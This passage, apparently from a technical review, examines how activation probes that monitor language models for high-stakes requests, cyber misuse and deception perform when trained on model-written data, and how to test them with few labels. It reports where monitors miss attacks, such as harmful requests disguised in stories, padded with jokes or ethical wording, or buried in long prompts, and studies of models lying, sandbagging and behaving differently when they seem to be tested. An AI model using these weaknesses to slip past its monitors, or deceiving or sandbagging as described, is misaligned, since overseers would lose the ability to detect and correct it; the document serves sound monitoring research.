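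Ye and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, SiDyP, for labels from language models. It compares each suspicious label with the labels of similar texts, keeps several possible labels and gradually refines them with a second model. On SemEval, it raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's labels from 52% to 64%. The method should work when most of the similar texts are labelled correctly. If the judge mislabels a whole group of similar texts, comparing their labels will reinforce the mistake.

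Relabelling a few examples by hand is the most reliable way to find a systematic error. In the word example, 100 of the 1,100 labelled positives are wrong, so a person who checks 50 at random should find four or five mistakes. If they find four and all contain the word, that is strong evidence of a systematic error. If the errors were random, the chance that all four would contain a particular word found in 10% of texts is one in 10,000.

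Correcting those four labels barely changes the training set, but the developer can use the pattern to fix the rest. This means clarifying the judge's instructions, which caused the error, and relabeling the 200 texts that contain the word.

If the judge keeps making the mistake, the developer can have a generator write harmless texts that contain the word, and label them according to the generator's instructions instead of using the judge. If the developer adds 300 of these to the 100 mislabelled texts, three-quarters of the harmless texts with the word will have the correct label. An ideal probe would then score such texts at about 0.25 instead of 1, and could again tell them apart from the true positives.

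## How probes trained on model-written data perform on real data

Probes trained on model-written text usually do worse on real text than on more text from the same generator, but the drop varies widely. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe lost about 0.08 AUROC. A version of Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe trained only on simulated attacks lost 0.24 on a stricter measure.

Model-written data can differ from real data in at least five ways, and most measured drops combine several of them.

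| Difference | Example | How it can mislead a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and style | The generator marks danger with words like "crisis" | The probe reacts to the word instead of the danger |
| Length and structure | Training messages have 100 tokens and real ones have 800 | A short dangerous passage gets lost in the rest |
| Missing kinds | No training example involves an AI agent using tools | The probe has no examples of what the property looks like there |
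| Exaggerated cases | Every positive is an obvious emergency | Danger described calmly gets a low score |
| Instructed behaviour | The model lies because its prompt told it to | The probe detects the instruction instead of the lie |

### From synthetic messages to outside conversations

On held-out synthetic messages, the high-stakes probe had an AUROC above 0.99. On six outside data sets, its mean AUROC was 0.916.

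Five of the six sets come from real sources: chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The sixth, ToolACE, contains model-written conversations with an assistant that uses tools.

McKenzie and colleagues measured how far each set was from their synthetic data. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares how often each token occurs:

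KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)],

where P(w) is the token's share of the test set and Q(w) is its share of the synthetic data. If the shares are identical, the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms, a token that makes up 2% of the test set but only 0.5% of the synthetic data adds 0.02 × ln 4 ≈ 0.03. The other measure, perplexity, captures how hard the text is for Llama-3.3-70B to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

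| Test set | Mean length in tokens | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic messages | 99 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Chatbot conversations (HH-RLHF) | 276 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| Medical reports (MT Samples) | 785 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| Doctor–patient dialogues (MTS Dialog) | 328 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| Tool use (ToolACE) | 804 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| Mental health posts | 170 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| Provocative prompts (Aya Redteaming) | 23 | 0.82 | 14.98 |

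The outside texts differ from the training data on these measures, but the measures predict poorly where a probe will fail. The provocative prompts had the vocabulary closest to the training data, yet the probe's AUROC on them was 0.90, compared with 0.95 on the chatbot conversations.

Checkervarty tested high-stakes probes on four of the same sets, using 590 generated examples and prompts that described each kind of conversation. The mean AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 on the three sets from real sources and 0.82 on ToolACE. ToolACE was the only set written by a model, so differences in how real people write cannot be the only reason probes do worse on some sets.

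Missing kinds of training examples and missing context better explain the probe's errors on ToolACE. McKenzie and colleagues did not include tool use in their training topics, and some ToolACE conversations are high-stakes only because of where the assistant is deployed. For example, looking up a share price seems routine, but it can be high-stakes if a financial company uses the answer for live trading. The probe missed many such cases.

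On the mental health posts, the probe raised false alarms for very short posts, such as "Seriously kidding", and for long posts that mixed alarming phrases with ways of coping or polite thanks to readers. It did worse on this set than almost all the language models in the comparison. Wrong labels probably don't explain this, since human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of the posts they checked. On the provocative prompts, the reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time, so some of the probe's apparent errors there may be reasonable disagreements. These percentages are rough because the reviewers checked only about 20 examples per set.

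The drop from 0.99 to 0.916 also overstates the harm done by synthetic training if the outside sets are harder for every monitor. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge the conversations and not trained on the synthetic data, had a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one comparison by McKenzie and colleagues and 0.970 in another. By the first figure, a monitor with no synthetic training would show most of the same drop, and by the second only about a quarter of it.

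### Words, tone and exaggerated cases

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts by hand to find the probe's weaknesses. The probe reacted to the word "emergency" even when it was harmless, and it sometimes gave dangerous requests lower scores if they contained jokes. Ethical-sounding language could also lower the scores, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". A harmless setting could have the same effect, as in a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street.

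For example, an attention probe gave the word "jammer" a high-stakes score in a request about a signal jammer. But it gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", which had low-stakes scores, so it classified the whole request as low-stakes.

The synthetic messages probably contributed to some of these mistakes. GPT-4o tended to write about danger earnestly, as in a complaint about a building site that "endangers us all", whereas real users may joke about danger or mention it in passing. The humour failures could also come from the probed model, Llama. If Llama represents a request as a joke, its activations may contain little sign of danger for a probe to detect.

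Exaggerated positives may also explain why the probe mostly underestimated the stakes on the outside sets, compared with GPT-4o's ratings. If every positive in training is an obvious emergency, a less obvious danger will score somewhere between the two classes. Setting the threshold on real negatives can correct a uniform shift in scores, but not errors in how the probe ranks conversations.

The outside tests don't show how the probe handles borderline cases, because GPT-4o had filtered those out of the test sets as well as the training set. If a fifth of the positives and a fifth of the negatives in real traffic were borderline, 36% of positive-negative pairs would include at least one borderline case. If the probe ranked 70% of those pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.916 on clear cases would fall to 0.64 × 0.916 + 0.36 × 0.70 ≈ 0.84 overall.

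### When more generated examples stop helping

Checkervarty compared probes trained on generated examples with probes trained on examples from the same sources as the test sets. When the training examples were all of the kind being tested, the fitted learning curves flattened out at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with examples from the test sources, but at 0.84 to 0.96 with generated ones. The generated examples did worst for instruction-following, where adding more of the same kind did not close the gap.

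Better prompts can improve probes' performance on real data, as the earlier results with prompts based on real samples showed. Checkervarty also tried red-teaming, in which an attacker model searches for conversations that fool the current probe and a judge model checks them. Ten rounds raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies, but none of the resulting probes beat the best one trained on data from ordinary prompts. An attacker model can find a probe's mistakes, but its conversations may be no closer than the generator's to what real users will write.

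The gap can be concentrated in one kind of conversation. The harmful-reply probes trained on 590 examples from detailed prompts had a mean AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97 on three test sets but only 0.74 on the fourth, which combines ordinary chatbot conversations with some of the most harmful attempts to attack a chatbot. Increasing the number of examples from 80 to 590 raised that score by just 0.02. Probes trained on the test sources averaged at least 0.984 over the four sets, so their AUROC on the fourth must have been at least 0.936. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes in that set.

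This comparison is somewhat unfair to generated data because some examples from the test sources are artificial. For instance, many of the refusals follow a template, and some of the replies that fail to follow an instruction are paraphrases of an earlier answer. A probe trained on the same source can learn the template and score almost perfectly, while a probe trained on generated data cannot. Some of the gap may therefore come from shortcuts in the test sets.

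### Simulated attacks and deployment traffic

Alfano and colleagues compared simulated and real use more directly by reporting their cyber-misuse probe's performance on each source of data separately. They set a strict threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations and a loose one to flag at most 5%.

| Source of test conversations | Harmful caught, strict | Harmless flagged, strict | Harmful caught, loose | Harmless flagged, loose |
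|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the strict threshold, the probe missed 27.3% of harmful deployment conversations, compared with 7.9% of simulated attacks. It also raised more false alarms on deployment conversations. Harmful and harmless conversations must therefore have been harder to tell apart in deployment, because a general drop in scores would have reduced false alarms.

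Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain this result, because just over half of the training conversations came from deployment. The earlier experiment comparing simulated training data with a mixture of sources helps separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. With only simulated attacks in training, the score was 0.239 lower on deployment and vendor conversations than on new simulated attacks, and the mixture reduced this gap to 0.094. Missing training data therefore seems to account for more than half of the original gap, and the rest may reflect harder conversations. The mixture also improved the scores of two simpler types of probe on deployment and vendor conversations, by 0.127 and 0.088.

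Changes within the simulated attacks had much less effect. A probe trained on direct requests lost 0.007 when tested on adversarial ones, less than the small loss from training on made-up tool output. The largest loss came from changing the model that acted in the conversations. On conversations from Reflection AI's own model, Beam, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1 conversations scored 0.897, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam conversations. A probe trained on Beam conversations showed no loss when tested on DeepSeek V4.1 conversations.

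Both probes read Beam's activations. When another model had produced a conversation, Alfano and colleagues replayed the recorded text through Beam. The difference of 0.029 is therefore an estimate of how much worse a probe performs when trained on activations from a model reading text it did not write, although the two models may also have behaved differently. The drop could be much larger for a property such as dishonesty.

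The false alarm rate on real data varies widely with the kind of traffic. At the loose threshold, the probe flagged 0.6% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, compared with 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations. The loose threshold was set on conversations chosen to be challenging, and ordinary programming is presumably easier to recognise as harmless.

### Length and structure in Google's Gemini probes

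Kramár and colleagues show how much a probe's design can compensate for a change in the length or structure of its input. Their training data consisted of short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They held out long prompts and jailbreaks (wording designed to get past safeguards) for testing. The table gives the share of attacks that each monitor missed.

| Attacks | Type in training data? | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
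|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised in a story | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. This almost solves the problem of long prompts, and the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts was 1.2%.

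An ordinary attention probe fails on long prompts because harmless text can dominate its score. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens and each gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 900 ordinary tokens around it, the attack receives 94% of the total weight. With 900,000, it receives less than 2%. If the probe instead averages within ten-token windows, the rest of the prompt has no effect on each window's average.

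Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%, but training took 22 times the resources. For this shift, a better design could therefore substitute for more varied data while using fewer resources.

Neither remedy was enough for multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of them, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The new windows did not improve results on existing jailbreaks. The main improvement there came from replacing the linear probe with an attention probe, which also passes each activation vector through a small neural network.

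The selected probe did worst on attacks disguised in a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative around each harmful request, and an automated check confirmed that the resulting answer was still harmful. A variant of the selected probe, which took the maximum over single tokens at test time, missed only 23% of these attacks, but it flagged 12.8% of innocent short security questions, while the selected probe flagged 6.7%.

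Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. Their main comparison provides stronger evidence for the importance of design, because all but one of the probes were trained on the same data. It does not show how many of the remaining multi-turn attacks a probe would catch if trained on more varied data.

These tests mainly measure the effects of length and structure, rather than of moving from synthetic to real text. Experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts used in training, while automated procedures produced the long and multi-turn attacks.

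Probes trained on long conversations can also perform worse on short requests. The cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues was trained mostly on long conversations involving tool use. At the loose threshold, it caught 94.7% of harmful requests within similar conversations but only 78.7% of the isolated requests in a public benchmark, CyberSecEval. Its AUROC on the benchmark was still 0.962, so a high AUROC again accompanied many missed positives.

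### Probes trained on instructed deception

The biggest question about deception probes is whether deception produced on request resembles deception that arises by itself. The best-known positive result comes from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two artificial data sets. One was the set described earlier, which pairs facts with opposite instructions. The other, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, contained role-play scenes in which a character had a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

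Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acted as a trader and hid its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge (sandbagging). Their probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

These results show that a probe trained on simple statements can transfer to very different conversations. They are weaker evidence about unprompted deception, because the model was told to underperform in the sandbagging test. The insider trading test is closer to unprompted deception, since the scenario gave the model a motive to lie without telling it to.

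### Detecting the lie or the instruction

When a probe is trained on opposite instructions, it is unclear what the probe learns to detect. Natarajan and colleagues label the training data by whether the system prompt instructs the model to be honest or dishonest, so a perfect training score shows only that the probe can distinguish the two instructions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how closely this label matches actual lying when the model writes its own answers. Suppose the two instructions are equally common. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the honest instruction and d_deceptive under the deceptive one, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" on this share of examples:

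½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

If the model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one, the two possible labels agree on every example, so the share is 1. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. Even unlimited data of this type cannot show which concept the probe has learned. If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the share is ½(0.95 + 0.60) = 0.775. The examples on which the labels differ could train the probe to detect lying, but only if someone labels whether the model actually lied.

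The paper tested such probes in a game where the model's instructions could require it to lie to a rival. The probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its truthful answers.

Training only on truthful answers creates another ambiguity. The correct answer is always the answer the model gives, so a probe could be tracking either one. When the model lied in the game, probes trained this way still identified the correct answer in its middle layers but pointed to the opposite answer in later layers. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive situations when labelled examples of deception exist.

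*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data that helps separate a lie from the situation around it. The labels mark whether the model knowingly says something false. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing data sets, with a follow-up question added. For example, after a truthful or deceptive answer, the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "yes" or "no".

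After a deceptive answer, "yes" is another lie and "no" is an honest admission. Both versions have the same pressure to deceive and the same first answer, so a probe that detected only those could not tell the versions apart. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes trained on this set detected sabotage effectively and caught deception the model had not put into words. This supports the idea that synthetic examples can work if their labels do not simply follow the instructions.

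### Lies told without instructions

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a lower AUROC for unprompted lies than for instructed ones. Models may lie without instructions mainly in unusual scenarios, so the study compared each lie with a truthful response to the same scenario. This rules out the scenario itself as the cause of the drop.

At the study's threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of unprompted lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model.

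An overall score would hide this failure, because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the larger model's test set were unprompted. A detector that caught every instructed lie and only 2% of the unprompted ones would still catch 96% of all the lies. A developer who wants to detect unprompted lies therefore needs to score them separately.

The study does not present the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies the detector missed were subtle. Models told to deceive may lie more blatantly, so the difference between instructed and unprompted lies could partly reflect exaggeration rather than a different internal process. Comparing instructed and unprompted lies of similar subtlety would help separate these explanations.

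*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on spontaneous deception and tested them on instructed deception, and vice versa. It also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together. Good detection therefore does not prove that a probe has found the process that causes the model to lie.

The problem probably extends beyond deception. Checkervarty, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) found that how training responses are produced matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response. For example, underperformance counts as sandbagging only if the model does it deliberately, whereas a reply can be rude whatever caused it.

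### Scenarios that look like tests

A model can show a behavior without being directly told to and still be in an obviously artificial situation. If it represents the situation as a test, its activations may differ from those in real use, and a probe could learn that difference.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs of evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They built a probe from questions about whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

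They then applied the probe to four sets of deception scenarios. It classified 100% of the insider trading prompts as test-like, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of the prompts in AI Liar, which has shorter scenarios that resemble real situations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same model and some of the same types of scenario.

If honest and deceptive replies look equally test-like, the artificial setting can't help a deception probe rank one above the other, so it doesn't inflate AUROC within that scenario. But it can still make the threshold wrong. Suppose a test-like setting adds 3 to the probe's score, deception adds 2, and the probe flags replies that score above 4. In the test, lies score 5 and honest replies score 3, so the probe classifies everything correctly. In deployment, without the added 3, lies score 2 and honest replies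 score 0, so the probe misses every lie even though its AUROC is still perfect.

AUROC can also be misleading if deceptive replies look more test-like than honest ones, because a deception probe could then do well in the test partly by detecting which conversations seem artificial. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this difference between deceptive and honest replies in conversations where the replies were scripted, but say it needs further investigation.

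Their probe is too inaccurate to settle the matter. It also scored some real users' maths questions like tests, apparently because they resemble benchmark problems. When the researchers told Llama to underperform and then changed its activations along the probe's direction, the model recovered less than 5% of its lost accuracy. Telling it in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83%. The probe may therefore detect features common in tests but not whatever causes the model to behave differently in them.

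### The missing comparison

Few studies compare human-written and model-written training sets of the same size and label quality, so it is unclear how much of the drop on real data comes from having a model write the examples. Checkervarty compared equal numbers of examples, but only one set came from the same sources as the tests. Alfano and colleagues used training sets of similar size and the same labelling method, but their deployment data differed from the simulated attacks in content as well as authorship. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* compared equal numbers of human-labelled and synthetic examples, but it tested fine-tuned text classifiers rather than probes.

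A cleaner experiment would start with several hundred human-written conversations. A generator would write the same number, matched for kind, length and severity, and the same people would label both sets without knowing which conversations were human-written. Researchers would then train identical probes on the two sets and test them on deployment data from a third source. Adding a set with human-written prompts and replies from the probed model would show whether the generator's prompts or its replies reduce probe performance more.

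## Testing a probe when reliable test labels are few

A developer with too few real examples to train a probe usually has too few to test it as well. They may have a few dozen confirmed positives, plenty of unlabelled conversations, and a judge model that labels them imperfectly. They can still run a useful test by following these steps:

1. Hold out whole kinds of conversation and whole sources of data.
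2. Keep examples that share a prompt, template or incident in the same split.
3. Run a word-count classifier and a prompted language model on the same test.
4. Label a small sample by hand to check the test labels.
5. Set the threshold on data that is not in the test set.
6. Repeat the measurements whenever the probed model changes.

### Splitting the data

A random split gives a test set that is much like the training set. Holding out a whole kind of conversation shows how the probe might handle a kind that nobody thought to generate. For the probe that detects false claims of completed tasks, the developer would train on three of the four kinds, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each kind has been held out once. If a generator wrote the training data, the test should also include text from another source.

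A probe can do better or worse on held-out sources than its development results suggest. McKenzie and colleagues used four of their six outside data sets during development and kept the other two for testing. On the first four, their high-stakes probe performed about as well as the language models they compared it with. In the final tests, it beat every model except Llama-3.3-70B on a set of provocative prompts but did worse than almost all of them on a set of mental health posts.

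Kramár and colleagues also chose the threshold on a validation set separate from the test set. The ordinary harmless prompts were all unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set, so a threshold could not do well just by fitting one type of traffic.

Related examples can leak between splits, just as near-copies can. Suppose a generator writes ten versions of each of 100 situations, and a random 80% of the 1,000 texts go into the training set. The chance that a test text has none of its nine other versions in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Duan (2026) prevented this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by keeping texts from the same template or contrast pair in the same split.

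### Two baselines

The word-count classifier should be trained on the same examples as the probe. If it scores about as well as the probe on the test set, there is little evidence that the probe has learned more than vocabulary. A second word-count classifier, trained and cross-validated on the test set, shows whether word counts alone can predict the test labels. If this one scores 0.98, even a perfect probe score is little evidence that the probe detects the property.

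The prompted language model's score indicates how hard the test is for a monitor that never saw the synthetic data. If the model's prompt is poor, the probe will look better than it is. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts per model and found that the choice mattered, especially for small models. Asking the model to reason before answering raised the mean AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. The developer should choose the prompt on development data, as with the probe's settings.

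### Why AUROC can mislead

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91 AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate, recall was only 43% for the best probe and 55% for the best language-model monitor. Recall at that rate was low on every test set except the medical reports.

AUROC hides this because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1%, where a monitor that interrupts users has to work, make up only a hundredth of that average. If a probe's recall rose from 43% to 55% throughout that range and stayed the same elsewhere, its AUROC would rise by only 0.0012.

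The choice of measure can change which monitor looks better. In one comparison, the probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B but lower recall at a 1% false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using their probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable because a second monitor checks the flagged conversations. A developer should report recall at the false positive rate the system will use.

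However, recall at a low false positive rate is hard to measure. The test set of doctor–patient dialogues has 86 conversations, half of them negative. One false positive among the 43 negatives gives a rate of 2.3%, so recall at 1% is the share of positives that score above every negative. One unusual or mislabelled conversation can change this figure a lot, so it is best to report AUROC as well, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did.

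### What small samples can show

Suppose a probe catches 18 of 20 known positives. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. If p is the measured share, n is the number of examples and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 of 20, this gives the range of about 70% to 97% mentioned earlier, and more positives narrow it slowly.

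| Positives caught | Plausible range for true recall |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |

A result of zero also needs an interval. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 300 negatives would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%. When there are no false alarms among n negatives, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. One language-model monitor tested by Alfano and colleagues flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. They report an upper limit of 0.12%, which is higher than the 0.09% given by 3/n because they used a two-sided interval.

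These calculations assume that the examples are independent, but related conversations aren't independent. The cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues, at its loose threshold, flagged 19.3% of the harmless conversations from the vendor Gray Swan. The published percentages imply that this was 11 of 57. If the 57 were independent, the standard error would be 5.2 percentage points. Alfano and colleagues resampled whole groups of related conversations and got 8.6 points. With that standard error, the 57 conversations estimate the rate about as precisely as 21 independent ones would.

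Grouping can also change what a score means. When Alfano and colleagues replayed Gray Swan's recorded attacks, their probe flagged about 93% of the successful ones. These attacks produced 77 different harmful behaviours, and the probe flagged every successful attack for only 61 of them (79%). The 79% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

To compare two probes, the developer should run both on the same examples and count the cases where only one of them is right. Suppose probe A catches 45 of 50 positives and probe B catches 40. If A catches nine that B misses and B catches four that A misses, the result is weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good probes would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time.

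### How random errors in test labels change AUROC

Wrong test labels make a good probe look worse. Let A be the probe's true AUROC, a the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. We assume the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class. If we pick one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random, there are four possibilities.

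| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Probability | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Negative | Positive | ab | 1 − A |
| Positive | Positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Negative | Negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2.

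This is the ranking-loss result from *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, restated for AUROC. With 13% errors in each class, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.13 ≈ 0.83, and even a perfect probe would score only 0.87. A developer who knows a and b can estimate A by reversing the formula.

The formula can also show when label errors are not random. Since A cannot exceed 1, the measured AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (a + b)/2, apart from sampling error. On the provocative prompts, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time. If the reviewers were right and GPT-4o's mistakes were random, no monitor could score much above 0.75. McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored 0.90, which would be too high even if the true agreement rate were about 88%, the top of its interval.

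There are two likely explanations. The reviewers may have made many of the mistakes themselves, since they often disagreed with each other. Or the probe may have matched GPT-4o's judgement on prompts where people differed. This could happen even if the probe had not learned to copy GPT-4o's labels in training, because language models may agree with one another about such prompts. A prompted Llama-3.3-70B also scored well on this set without being trained on those labels.

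Label errors can lower measured recall at a low false positive rate much more than they lower AUROC. Suppose 2% of the labelled negatives are really positive and all the labelled positives are correct. A perfect probe ranks the mislabelled texts among the other positives. To flag only 1% of the labelled negatives, the threshold has to exclude half of the mislabelled texts, which also excludes about half of the correctly labelled positives. Measured recall is then about 50%, although the probe makes no mistakes and its AUROC is still 0.99. A developer should therefore read the highest-scoring negatives before concluding that a probe has poor recall.

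### When the same judge labels the training and test data

If the same judge labels both the training and test sets, its systematic mistakes can make a bad probe look better than a good one. In the earlier example, the judge labels a text positive whenever it contains a certain word. The table compares a probe that copies this judge exactly with one that is always right, assuming 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, where 100 of the negatives contain the word.

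| Probe | AUROC on the judge's labels | AUROC on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Always right | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A developer who selects probes by their score on the judge's labels would choose the wrong one. A larger test set would only make the choice look more certain. The formula for random errors does not apply, because the same word affects both the copying probe's scores and the judge's mistakes.

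Alfano and colleagues used the same language-model workflow to label the training, validation and test data for their cyber-misuse probe. Many of the probe's apparent false alarms in harmful conversations seemed to contain harm that the workflow had missed. Alfano and colleagues left the labels and scores unchanged, so the probe's real false positive rate on chunks is probably lower than the measured 10.8%.

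The probe's recall is less certain. If both the workflow and the probe missed a harmful chunk, it counts as a true negative, so reading the false alarms cannot reveal it. The probe's advantage over other monitors is also uncertain. It found far more of the chunks that the workflow had labelled harmful than the single-call language models did, but it was trained on a million of the workflow's labels, while they had only a written policy. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each monitor predicts the workflow's decisions rather than how well it detects harm.

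Tests with labels from other sources help separate these possibilities. Gray Swan's judge labeled which of its attacks had succeeded, and the probe still caught most of the successful ones. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than patterns specific to one workflow. The probe lost its lead on the public benchmark CyberSecEval, whose labels come from how its prompts were made. It scored 0.867 on the measure restricted to low false positive rates, while the three language-model monitors scored between 0.877 and 0.893. This does not prove that shared labels caused the probe's lead elsewhere, because the benchmark's short requests also differ from the probe's training data.

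Because language-model judges can share mistakes, a sample labelled by people is a better check than a second judge.

### How to spend 200 hand labels

If positives are rare, choosing 200 conversations at random wastes most of the labels on obvious negatives. It is better to sort the conversations by probe score, label a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the results.

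Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled conversations and the probe flags the 200 highest-scoring ones. The developer splits the rest into the next 800 and the lowest 9,000, then labels a random sample from each group.

| Group by probe score | Conversations | Labelled by hand | Positives found | Conversations each label represents | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 45 | 3.3 | 150 |
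| Next highest | 800 | 60 | 6 | 13.3 | 80 |
| Lowest | 9,000 | 80 | 0 | 112.5 | 0 |

The sample contains 51 positives, whereas 200 conversations chosen at random would probably contain about five. The probe flagged 45 of the 51, or 88%, but this is a misleading estimate of its recall because the sample overrepresents flagged conversations. Weighting each label by the number of conversations it represents corrects this, giving 150 flagged positives out of an estimated 230, or 65%.

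In the sample, 45 of 60 alarms were correct. This gives a fairly good estimate of precision, 75%, with a plausible range of 63% to 84%. Recall is much less certain because of the lowest group. None of the 80 labels in that group were positive, but this is compatible with a rate of almost 4%, which would mean up to about 340 more positives and a recall as low as 26%. A single positive among those 80 would have lowered the recall estimate from 65% to 44%.

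The best way to divide the labels depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the total number of positives as precisely as possible, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to

N√(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of the group and p is a rough guess of the share that is positive. With guesses of 75%, 10% and 0.2%, this puts 24, 66 and 110 labels in the three groups. The example uses more labels on flagged conversations because the developer also wants to know how many alarms are correct.

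Even using all 200 labels on the lowest group would not show that it contains few positives, because a rate of 1.5%, or 135 conversations, would still be plausible if none were found. The developer can run a judge model on that group, treat the conversations it marks as positive as a fourth group, and label many of them. Positives that both the probe and the judge miss will stay hidden, so a separate set of known positives is still the best test of recall.

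The people labelling should not see the probe's score or the judge's label, because either could influence them, and they should be able to mark a case as unclear. McKenzie and colleagues had two people label each conversation in their check, which shows how much of the disagreement with a judge could come from human inconsistency. The same 200 labels, with the same weights, can also be used to estimate the judge's error rates, a and b.

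### Setting the threshold

The data for setting the threshold must be separate from the test data, or the measured false positive rate will match the target by design. Negatives are usually plentiful, but setting a strict threshold requires many of them. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent negatives, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds f is (1 − f)ⁿ. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 29 negatives for f = 10%, 59 for f = 5% and 299 for f = 1%.

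*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies this rule to monitors for AI agents. One of its settings had only 23 independent groups of negatives, which was too few for either a 5% or a 10% limit. The procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

A threshold can fail on new data even when it was set with enough negatives. In another setting from the same paper, the threshold was set for a 10% false positive rate, and the 95% upper limit on the calibration data was 8.9%. On the test data, the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75). A rate that high would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test negatives must have differed. Alfano and colleagues tested their threshold on data from the same mixture of sources as their validation data and came much closer to their target, with a rate of 5.4% against a target of 5%.

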